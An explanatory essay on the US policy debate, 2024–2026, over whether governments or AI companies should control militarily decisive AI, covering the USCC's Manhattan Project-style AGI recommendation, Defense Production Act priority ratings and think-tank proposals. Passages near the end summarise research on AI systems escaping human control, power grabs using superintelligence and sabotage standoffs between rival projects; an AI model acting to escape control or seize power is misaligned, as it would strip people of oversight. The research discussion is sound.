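# The argument that governments, not companies, should hold decisive AI power in US policy debate, 2024–2026

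## What the claim says and what it has been used to justify

In the United States, private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the armed forces buy access to them by contract. Since 2024, critics have objected to this arrangement on principle. They argue that AI is becoming a source of military power great enough to decide wars, and that nobody elected the executives who decide how companies build it and what customers may do with it. They conclude that such decisions belong to a publicly accountable government. This is the legitimacy claim. It often appears alongside the more familiar race argument, which holds that the government must act because a rival, usually China, may gain that power first. The debate has included a congressional commission's call in November 2024 for a Manhattan Project-style program to build artificial general intelligence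 (AGI), and the Pentagon's demand in early 2026 that the AI company Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of its models.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks; superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the small number of these labs helps lawmakers, who can keep track of a small group of firms. A lab's usage policy states what customers may not do with its model. Nationalization, in the strict sense, means the state taking a private company or its assets into public ownership, though many writers use the word much more broadly.

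### Why the question arose

The government built the first atomic bomb, so the question of whether a company should control it didn't arise. Private firms still help make components of nuclear weapons but may not possess an assembled one, as the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner notes in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The early internet also began with public money. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, traces it to research that the Pentagon's agency DARPA funded in the 1960s and 1970s, and adds that Washington kept control of the directory of internet names and addresses until 2016.

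Frontier models, by contrast, were built with no meaningful government role, Pyzyk finds, and the labs alone control the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Much of the money came from large cloud companies. Grogan (2026), in the preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion.

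*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), drawing on work by Mazzucato, points out that public investment paid for much of the foundational research behind deep learning, the technique current models are built on. That might support the argument that taxpayers should have a say because they paid, but the legitimacy claim does not depend on who paid. It would apply even to a lab that had never received public money. Private funding does change the means available to the government. With no frontier program of its own to direct, the government has relied on contracts, which Pyzyk calls the crudest lever it has.

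### The argument in premises

Written out, the claim runs like this:

1. Advanced AI gives, or will soon give, decisive military power.
2. Decisions about power of that kind must rest with people who answer to the public.
3. Company executives do not answer to the public.
4. So those decisions should not rest with company executives.

Aschenbrenner set out the argument in full in 2024. He reasons that society has decided democratic governments should control the military, and that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon. He concludes that the radical proposal is to leave it with private chief executives, not to move it to the government. In *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?* (November 2026), the *New York Times* columnist David French passed on a colleague's analogy that makes the same point. It compares the situation to the start of the Cold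 War, but with the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas in total control of the nuclear arsenal.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, Aschenbrenner's forecast that a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war. He is also an AI investor, as Axios pointed out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he is not a disinterested party. The labs have since given his forecast some support. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in offensive cyber operations. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the company thereby conceded that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That concession matters, but Mythos's capabilities still fall some way short of a weapon that decides wars.

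The second premise extends civilian control of the armed forces to a new kind of weapon. It rests on the old idea that only the state may use force or license it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that keeping this monopoly may require centralized AI development.

Executives answer to boards, investors, customers and courts, but none of these is the public. According to TechRadar's *'Find a way to work together'*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the most important national security decisions should go through "a democratically elected process" and its appointees rather than through him.

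The premises rule out executives but don't establish who should decide instead. To conclude that the government should, one also needs a part of government that answers to the public for the decision in question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has doubts about that. In a CBS interview quoted in the Obsolete newsletter's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could, and that he wondered about joint oversight by several democracies. The newsletter itself argues that no one voted for AGI, so a legitimate process would start with whether to build it at all. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and conclude that the labs should stop.

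### Three remedies

American writers and officials have mostly drawn one of three other conclusions.

The most drastic proposal is that the state should take over development. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to seek the expropriation of the AI companies, whose owners, he says, hold a weapon of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner also describes a government project, but mainly as a prediction. He doubts it needs literal nationalization and pictures something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government.

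Others conclude that companies should keep their labs and sell to the military with no limits beyond the law. Nathan Leamer, who heads the advocacy group Build American AI, argued for this in The Washington Times in February 2026. His model is Ford, which built B-24 bombers in the Second World War and never asked to review the target lists. In his view, contractors should supply the tools and leave decisions about force to the people voters chose to bear that responsibility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed the same view in a post quoted by Deseret News (2026), where he accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations.

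The remaining possibility is that Congress should write the limits. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, the country needs new legal restrictions on those military activities, and perhaps stronger legal protections for companies that sell to the government. French asks for a "legal and political infrastructure" that puts the instruments of destruction under democratic control. Either an act of Congress or a federal takeover would fit that description about equally well.

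A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. Suppose a lab licenses its model to the military for planning and intelligence work. Its usage policy prohibits assembling files on Americans from data that brokers sell, and choosing and firing on targets without a person approving the shot, but no statute forbids either use. (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes two similar exclusions.) Under the legitimacy claim, the policy is already wrong, because unelected executives have ruled out two things that the law does not forbid an elected government to do.

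Under a takeover, the exclusions lapse unless executive branch officials reissue them as government rules. The same officials also make every other decision the company used to make, including what the lab trains next, when it releases a model and who else may use it. Any remaining restraint has to come from Congress, the courts, or officers who refuse unlawful orders.

If the lab instead sells without limits, it keeps its owners and research plans and gives up only the two exclusions. No statute covers either use, so the Pentagon decides both questions alone. Its decision-makers are appointees of an elected president, which provides some public accountability, but less than a vote on the matter would.

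If Congress writes the limits, legislators consider each use separately. They might ban the files on Americans and allow autonomous fire under conditions. Their decision would bind the military whichever supplier it uses, and it would bind a state-run lab too. Until Congress votes, either the lab's exclusions or the Pentagon's discretion must prevail, and the three premises do not quite settle which. Two people who both want Congress to decide can therefore still disagree sharply about the current contract.

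Whether selling a model to the government without limits satisfies the claim depends on which analogy fits. Ford had no further control over a bomber once it was delivered, whereas a lab still has the model's weights and is training its successor. If a model is like a bomber, a sale without limits fully satisfies the claim. If it is more like French's privately held arsenal, the same sale gives the government some uses but leaves the arsenal in private hands. In *Gods and demons* (2026), David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute is closer to the second view. He finds the Pentagon's position defensible for specific military uses at the technology's present level, but doubts that it will remain so once AI is used throughout security and civil life.

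One reply on Anthropic's behalf is that refusing to sell something is not the same as commanding an army. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes the clash with Anthropic as, rhetoric aside, a procurement disagreement in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. Amodei likewise accepts that the department makes military decisions and may pick another contractor. The reply is strong as long as another contractor exists. It is weaker with only a handful of frontier labs, and if all of them excluded the same use, their refusals would in practice come close to a veto, whatever each company intended.

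### Separating legitimacy from the race with China

The race argument and the legitimacy claim often appear together. One way to tell them apart is to remove the rival state from a passage and see whether it still gives a reason for the government to decide. If it doesn't, the passage makes a race argument, not a legitimacy claim.

Aschenbrenner's chapter contains both kinds of argument. His worry about the chain of command doesn't depend on a foreign enemy, because he fears that chief executives with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. "Decisive military power" in the first premise can therefore mean power over one's own country. His section on security mostly does depend on a foreign enemy. It is about foreign states, China above all, stealing models, and he writes that security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project. A reader could therefore reject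 everything he says about unelected executives and still reach his conclusion.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) begins its case by claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, a reason that depends on rivalry with China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) objects to a corporate project on grounds that would apply even without that rivalry. It argues that a private actor would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits broadly. But it also warns that a national project would alarm other states, and it proposes a partnership between allied governments and companies instead, so doubting the legitimacy of company control need not lead to supporting a state monopoly.

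One kind of argument passes the test without being a legitimacy claim. Aschenbrenner also says that startups under commercial pressure will cut corners on safety. This too would be true in a world with no rival states, but it concerns competence and incentives. A company could answer it by being careful enough, though that would not answer the objection that the company is unelected. A passage counts as a legitimacy claim only if part of its reason is that the people deciding do not answer to the public.

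### Six steps of state control

The remedies concern who should decide, not how much control the state actually has over a lab, which is a matter of degree.

| Step | What the state can do | Who settles a disputed military use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purchase on the company's terms | Buy access under the usage policy | The company |
| 2. Purchase on the state's terms | Buy access for any lawful use, if the company agrees to sell | The military, within the law |
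| 3. Government testing before release | Examine a model before the public can use it | Whoever the purchase contract names; testing alone does not change this |
| 4. Compulsory orders | Require a company to report, or to accept and prioritize defense work | The state, as far as the order and the courts allow |
| 5. Equity stakes | Hold shares in the company | Depends on the voting rights |
| 6. State-run development | Own the lab or direct its work | The state |

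Government purchases and voluntary testing are forms of partnership, in which the companies keep ownership and control of development and the state buys, funds, tests or advises by agreement. Takeover begins when the state owns or runs frontier development, or can direct it against a company's will. Compulsory orders can fall short of a takeover or amount to one, depending on what they require. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defense orders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act to make developers share safety-test results, but left them in charge of their research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might also use it to force contracts on the labs and bring their work into a single project, which would come close to nationalization without changing who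 owns the labs.

The steps do not always come in the same order. The Cairo Review expects a gradual escalation in the United States, from reporting and testing through conditions on release to classified joint work, with seizure an option only if those fail or a crisis strikes. But the 2023 order made reporting compulsory years before the Pentagon quarreled with Anthropic over terms of purchase. A higher step also does not always bring more control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends capping or suspending the voting rights of any public stake in an AI company. A state holding such shares could have less control over a lab than a state that issued one well-drafted order.

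Much of the disagreement about whether nationalization has "already begun" comes from differing definitions. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls, and by that definition it has. R Street Institute, which opposes nationalization in any form, reserves "hard" nationalization for outright government ownership and calls equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships "soft". *Soft Nationalization* defines its title term as a gradual build-up of government control through many policy levers while the labs stay privately owned. This last definition is the most useful because it covers control that the state gains through contracts, orders, security rules or licensing without taking ownership.

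Sale without limits is step 2 on the scale, and a full takeover is step 6. Limits written by Congress are not a separate step, because a statute can restrict the military as well as the company at any step.

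## November 2024: a commission calls for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report. Its first recommendation was a Manhattan Project-style government program to build AGI. The commission proposed funding private companies and giving them priority for the supplies they need, not the state takeover that the program's name suggests.

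Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken explains that Congress approved closer trade but wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the 12 members, who hold hearings and publish an annual report but can only advise. Another commissioner, Leland Miller, told ChinaTalk that they leave current problems to everyone else in Washington and look for future ones, which may help explain why their top recommendation concerned a technology that did not yet exist.

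The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and lists the AGI program first among the ten it marks as most important. All 12 members voted for the report, but they were voting on the whole document, including its advice on small parcels and battery imports, so the vote shows little about how strongly any member felt about AGI.

The commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the money to pay for them. It should also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The recommendation does not specify a sum, a deadline or an agency to run the program.

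The commission also sets an unclear goal. It defines AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equaled a competent accountant, physicist and lawyer might meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Congress therefore could not have used this definition to tell when the program had succeeded.

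### How a DX rating works

Long contracts are an ordinary tool that lets a company borrow against several years of government business instead of one. The DX rating, which comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), is the coercive part of the proposal.

The Commerce Department carries out the act's priority powers through rules called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. An order under these rules is rated either DO, the routine rating, or DX, the higher one. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense decides which programs receive a DX rating. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave it to the armored trucks that the military was rushing to Iraq to protect troops from roadside bombs. If a supplier cannot deliver everything on time, DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of orders with no rating.

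Suppose Congress had created the AGI program, the secretary had given it a DX rating, and the Pentagon had hired a cloud company to build a data center for it. If the cloud company then ordered 12,000 AI chips from an American chip company, its order would have to show the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the purchase was for national defense.

The chip company has ten working days to accept or reject the order. If it normally sells such chips, it generally has to accept. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale, but not because it has already promised the chips to commercial customers. It also may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

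Say the company can deliver 20,000 chips that quarter and has already promised all of them. The table shows who gets chips before the new order, after it, and after a larger order for 17,000.

| Customer | Before the new order | New DX order for 12,000 | New DX order for 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile program, earlier DX order | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AGI program, new DX order | – | 12,000 | 17,000 |
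| Army, DO order | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Commercial customers, no rating | 15,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The missile program keeps its chips in every case, because a new DX order cannot displace an earlier one. If the cloud company had asked for all 20,000, the chip company would have had to turn down that delivery date and offer the earliest one it could meet.

The chip company must also pass the rating on to American suppliers whose parts it needs for the order, and they must rearrange their schedules in the same way. The act protects a company from damages claims by customers whose deliveries are late because it complied. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

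A rating changes the order in which customers receive chips but does not increase the supply. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and the act does not bind Taiwanese manufacturers. At first, the commission's proposal would therefore have mainly disadvantaged other American buyers of the same chips, including rival AI companies, because labs in the program would have been served first. Unless its contract said otherwise, a lab in the program would still have owned any models it trained.

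On the six-step scale of state control, the contracts belong at step 1 or 2, depending on their terms, and the rating belongs at step 4. How far the government could have used the rating to compel the labs themselves depends on whether a model counts as one of the "items" in the AI ecosystem, which the commission did not specify. This question became practical in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic.

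### A race argument that pays the companies

The case for the program rests almost entirely on competition with a rival state. The recommendation doesn't name China, but the word "racing" implies a rival. The commission describes this competition in its summary of the technology chapter, where it argues that whichever country takes the lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor. This resembles the first premise of the legitimacy claim, that AI gives decisive power. The recommendation contains no counterpart to the other two premises, which concern who answers to the public. The technology chapter's summary and key findings don't mention AGI or question whether companies are entitled to build powerful AI.

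If the commission objects to any form of ownership, it is China's. It blames inefficiencies in China on a "state-directed innovation system" and describes some Chinese model developers as only "ostensibly private". Commissioners who held that view had good reason to favor hiring American companies and leaving them privately owned.

This silence does not prove that the commissioners had no view on whether an elected official or a chief executive should control an American lab. That is a question about the American constitution, and it falls largely outside the commission's legal duty to report on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. If they had a view, they did not use it to justify the program.

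The wartime Manhattan Project is a less favorable comparison for the proposal than its drafters probably intended. Private companies did much of the work on the bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hiring contractors is therefore consistent with the original project. But the Army directed the work, and the government owned the main plants and the finished weapons, so DuPont could not have sold plutonium to another customer or set conditions on its use.

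The commission invoked the Manhattan Project's name and urgency but did not propose government ownership. Under its recommendation, a lab could have taken public money for years, trained an AGI on chips secured through the DX rating, and kept the weights. Congress could have written different terms into the law, but the commission did not ask it to in the recommendation.

Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who did most to explain the idea in public, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. He described a race between countries to Reuters, saying that those first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power and that China was racing toward AGI. His example of what the government might do was much more modest than the Manhattan Project. According to ThePrint, he said that energy infrastructure was a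 bottleneck for training large models and suggested that faster permits for data centers could show how a public-private partnership would speed up AI development.

The Manhattan Project label had already been used for a plan friendly to industry. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. The draft also called for an immediate review of "burdensome" AI regulations and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate models and protect them from foreign adversaries. This would have given industry a leading part in its own oversight, which would do little to reassure people who think unelected executives have too much say over militarily decisive AI. Meanwhile, Aschenbrenner's forecast of some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 was circulating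 among former lab employees.

### Was China racing toward AGI?

The commission's case depended heavily on there being a race with China to build AGI. Soon after the report came out, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the Obsolete newsletter, objected that it gave hardly any evidence that the Chinese government was in such a race.

The key findings on AI support his point. According to them, China wants AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare". A country could pursue all of these with systems well short of AGI. The findings also put the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models. The closest they come to describing an AGI race is a remark that China has numerous efforts under way to develop advanced models, which was true of several countries in 2024.

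RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the "race to AGI" as a framing heard in Washington, and discussion in Beijing as less abstract and focused on industrial and economic applications. By 2030, China aims to have a $100 billion AI industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Kyle Chan told a House committee in 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming for broad use of AI, not AGI. Chan also co-wrote the RAND paper, so his testimony does not independently confirm its findings.

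One reasonable reply is that Beijing's slogans matter less than what Chinese companies are doing, and some of them are openly pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, had named it as his company's goal before the commission reported. RAND also expects Chinese AI to remain at least a close second to American AI, supported by both private competition and state investment. If a private Chinese lab reached AGI first, the Communist Party's focus on factory robots would do little to reassure American planners.

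Another reply is that China may be hiding its work. The commission made this argument about quantum computing a year later, in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). It states openly, as a presumption, that China is racing to build quantum computers able to break encryption and is probably concealing its most advanced work. A similar sentence about AGI in 2024 would have been more candid than leaving readers to assume that the evidence existed. But it would also have been hard to refute, because a claim of concealment is as consistent with a lack of evidence as with evidence.

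The evidence supports a serious contest over AI between the United States and China, with Chinese companies trying hard to catch up. It doesn't show a Chinese state program that would call for an American one. An American national AGI project might even help bring about such a Chinese program, as critics who warn that it would alarm other states have argued.

The legitimacy claim does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on there being a foreign rival. But the commission had not made that claim, so it could not rely on it instead.

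### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not create the program. It came closest in December 2025, when the annual defense policy act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The executive branch had revived the Manhattan Project comparison a month earlier with the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science.

None of the 27 public recommendations on the commission's 2025 list calls for an AGI program or proposes anything for the frontier labs. A 28th, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified. The main national technology goal that year was instead "Quantum First" by 2030, with public funding for quantum computing and secure communications. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) described the initiative as also covering AI, but the recommendation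 mentions AI only in a parenthesis, as another field whose leader would gain a lasting advantage in intelligence and targeting.

The 2025 list's AI recommendations deal mostly with hardware. The commission wanted advanced chips that are subject to export controls to carry tracking technology. It also proposed that customers in countries of concern could only rent such chips above a certain level of performance through the cloud, not buy them. Cloud providers would have to identify these customers and report suspicious activity.

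The same 2025 list shows that the commissioners were willing to propose public ownership. They asked Congress for a government-owned, contractor-operated factory that could switch quickly between different kinds of aerial and naval drones. This is much closer to Hanford than anything in the AGI recommendation. They also proposed a public finance body that could take equity stakes in domestic industry, possibly with a board appointed by the leaders of both parties in Congress. The commission made no such public proposal that year for the companies training frontier models.

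The commission did not repeat its AGI recommendation in 2025, though that doesn't mean it withdrew it. Still, the commission does repeat itself when it wants to press a point. In its 2025 proposal on foreign investment, for example, it reminded Congress of related recommendations it had made in 2017 and 2023.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March 2026, still repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but it is about how China's open models, which anyone can download and run, reinforce Chinese manufacturing. The paper argues that the spread of cheap models through factories, logistics networks and robotics brings advantages that a higher benchmark score cannot easily match. This complicates the 2024 recommendation, because if wide use matters as much as having the best model, acquiring AGI first is no longer obviously the way to win.

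The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, 2026. The commission's chair, Randall Schriver, and vice chair, Mike Kuiken, had both been commissioners in 2024. The report's AI chapter is about China's attempt to control the whole AI technology chain, from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports 30 recommendations and describes the main ones on AI. None of those revives the AGI program or addresses who should control American labs, but the recommendations it doesn't describe may do so.

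One of them would have the federal government regulate the use of Chinese open models inside the United States. For designated uses, such as critical infrastructure and national security, a model would need an independent security assessment and an authorization that expires. This would give the government power over which AI people may use, and the stated reason is the risk that Chinese models pose to data and networks.

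Another proposal, from 2026, addresses the problem that the DX rating was meant to solve. In 2024 the rating would have given an American program priority over other buyers. Now, according to Radio Free Asia, the commission wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not crowd out manufacturing and AI capacity that the United States needs, including advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging. Chips remained central to the commission's view of the race. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying CNBC, cites its finding that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of American export restrictions.

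## Late 2024 to 2025: research institutes debate a government AGI project

The commission did not specify who would command its AGI program or who would own the results. Researchers at a few institutes and universities worked on both questions between August 2024 and September 2025. Most did not recommend that the government build AGI.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed a project led by the US government that would include its allies and the AI companies. The paper is dated September 2024, but he posted it in July 2025. In *Soft Nationalization*, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis forecast how Washington would gradually gain power over the labs, without recommending it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position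 on whether the government should run AGI development and asks how to make such a project less dangerous.

Other publications opposed a government AGI project. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, describe a "US National Project" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* but consider it too dangerous to pursue. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of doubt, that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that nobody should build AGI for now.

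| Author | Who owns the models | Who commands | Legal instrument | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Not settled, but companies would profit | The US government, after consulting allies and companies | Agreement among allied governments; contracts with companies | Legitimacy, security, safety and peace |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Possibly still the companies | The executive branch, with an expert board that can block training | DPA contracts; an act of Congress for the board | Security and safety |
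| Cheng and Katzke | The companies | The companies, under growing government control | Many separate rules, orders and contracts | National security |
| Barnett and Scher, on the project they oppose | Depends on whether the state takes over labs, starts its own or forms a partnership | Government officials | Possibly the DPA | The race; the state's monopoly on force |
| Forethought | Several competing projects | Each project, under regulation | Ordinary regulation | Avoiding concentrated power |
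| Aguirre | Nobody, because nobody builds AGI | – | Legal caps on computing power; liability; safety rules | Safety; a choice for humanity as a whole |

### Belfield's seven criteria

Belfield compares three ways for the West to build advanced AI. Companies could carry on alone, the US government could run a national project, or it could lead a partnership with companies and with allies such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. He ranks the three from 1 (best) to 3 on seven criteria.

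| Criterion | What a good project does | Companies | US alone | US with allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Wins wide acceptance as fair and shares the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Keeps its models from thieves | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Releases nothing until rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Avoids a race that tempts developers to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
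| Peaceful | Avoids provoking instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Stops its own operators from using AI to control people or erode democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | Stands a real chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks a national project above a company project on legitimacy, as the legitimacy claim would predict, but he ranks companies higher on four of the other six criteria. He does not add up the ranks. Adding them gives these two options 16 points each and the allied partnership 10, where lower is better. The totals are weak evidence, because the ranks are his own judgments and there is no special reason to weight them equally. They do show that someone can accept the objection to unelected executives and still see no overall gain from handing AGI to one government.

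Belfield also applies that objection more widely than Aschenbrenner does. He thinks a national project has its own legitimacy problem, because one country would be making decisions that could affect everyone, including people in other countries who, unlike Americans, can't vote out the US president.

His partnership only partly solves this. Allies would contribute money, chips and researchers, and Belfield expects Washington to notify and consult them. He doesn't expect it to give them votes, since voting could bring gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The allies could threaten to leave, which is a serious threat while the project needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. The threat would be weaker after the project had trained its most capable model, on computers that Belfield would put inside the United States.

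He models the companies' role on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin leads contractors from several countries. He wants the AI companies to join willingly and make a profit. Buying them out could cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. He adds that no government would want to crash the S&P 500 stock index, and the technology sector makes up about a third of its value.

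In the fourth of the plan's five phases, though, the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects if it was going well. That would leave a single Western project in which Washington made the final decisions, and some of Belfield's criticism of a national project would apply to his own plan. Forethought later studied AGI development by a group of governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but said it had no current plans to continue most of that work.

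### Keeping the state's monopoly on force

Barnett and Scher's point about the state's monopoly on violence gives a different reason for government control. If a company's AI systems could defeat the police or the army, the state would lack the means to enforce its laws.

This supports state control, but it isn't the legitimacy claim, because it would give a dictator and an elected president the same reason to seize the labs. Separately, as one of about 400 research questions in their paper, they ask how a national project could be publicly accountable, "if this is a goal". The remark about violence explains why a government that had already chosen a national project would need a plan for bringing in the other labs, and is not a recommendation.

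Barnett and Scher oppose a national project mainly because it would race to build AI far smarter than human experts, and perhaps to gain a military lead large enough to control AI development everywhere else. They list seven ways it could fail, including war, AI systems that escape human control, and an authoritarian power grab at home. They rate a national project as high-risk for both war and "lock-in", a harmful regime or set of values that nobody can later dislodge. They rate development by lightly regulated companies as medium-risk for both. In their assessment, the risk of losing control of AI is high either way, and only the risk of misuse by terrorists and others is lower with a national project, because it could better stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

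A rival might try to sabotage the project before it could succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher, who examine a similar standoff, think sabotage could range from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centers. They add that the standoff would stay stable only if security at the main projects kept out terrorists but still let rival states follow one another's progress. A government project built to keep out Chinese spies would not meet the second condition, and a rival that could no longer follow its progress might assume the worst.

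### How far the security argument goes

Security was the most practical argument for involving the government, and *America's Superintelligence Project* starts from it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a RAND report found that without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. RAND grades protection on five levels, the top two of which are meant to defend against attacks by states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level.

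He also describes what the top levels would mean for staff. At many government facilities, employees work in cramped, windowless rooms and leave their phones outside. Vetting can cover their finances, drug habits and sexual preferences. A company that introduced such rules on its own would struggle to recruit, and some of the rules, such as excluding non-citizens, could be illegal discrimination unless the government required them.

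All of this is a good reason for the government to set security rules and help labs meet them, but a weaker reason for a single project. Forethought accepts that one project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But a single project would also be a more tempting target, which could bring earlier and heavier attacks. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several labs.

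### Control without ownership

The Defense Production Act might let the US government create a single project without buying the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president may compel companies to accept defense contracts and may also control how the market distributes the materials, services and facilities that the work requires.

Suppose the president compels one of three frontier labs to train an AGI under a government contract, then orders chip makers and cloud companies to reserve nearly all their advanced capacity for that contract. The other two labs keep their staff, existing models and shareholders, but they can't get enough computing power to train new frontier models. This happens without any law forbidding them to compete and without the government buying any shares.

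Belfield reads the act more narrowly. He thinks it mainly makes companies fill government orders first, as a DX rating does, and gives officials little other power to direct a business. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading allows the stronger version, but concedes that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The disagreement matters for the legitimacy claim because, if the stronger reading is right, a president could use a 1950 law to bring AGI under government control, possibly without Congress ever voting on it.

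In August 2024, Cheng and Katzke thought outright nationalization was unlikely. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which controlled about 80% of the market for AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Nationalization would also have required American policymakers to reverse a four-decade move toward private provision.

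Instead, they expected the government to draw on thirteen sets of measures. For each situation it would choose a combination strong enough to protect national security but legally and politically feasible. At the mild end, it might monitor a lab's operations more closely or make the lab vet its customers. It could then limit large-scale research, decide who gets computing power, buy shares or take charge of daily operations. In extreme cases it might require key researchers to work for the state, with total nationalization as a last resort.

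This design suits a government that wants to control cyber operations and weapons development but does not want to run a chatbot business. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the obstacles to nationalization would stop mattering if officials became seriously worried about superintelligence. The reply was that ownership differs from control, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. That explains why officials might stop short of ownership, but not what they would do if they came to want every kind of control.

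The stated reason for all this is national security. Another commenter came closer to the legitimacy claim, puzzled by the assumption that private corporations would be allowed to make decisions that effectively determine the future.

Soft nationalization has its own accountability problem. Each measure can be small, and different agencies may adopt them for different reasons. Voters and Congress might never face a clear decision about whether the state should control the labs, even if the measures together eventually gave it that control.

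### Would the state stay accountable?

The legitimacy claim assumes that a government will still answer to the public after it acquires decisive AI. Forethought's main objection to a single project is that the government might stop doing so.

When several labs compete, each has rivals that understand the technology and have a reason to expose its misconduct. Competition also pushes labs to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society powerful tools too. A single project would weaken both checks. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president can follow one project more closely than five.

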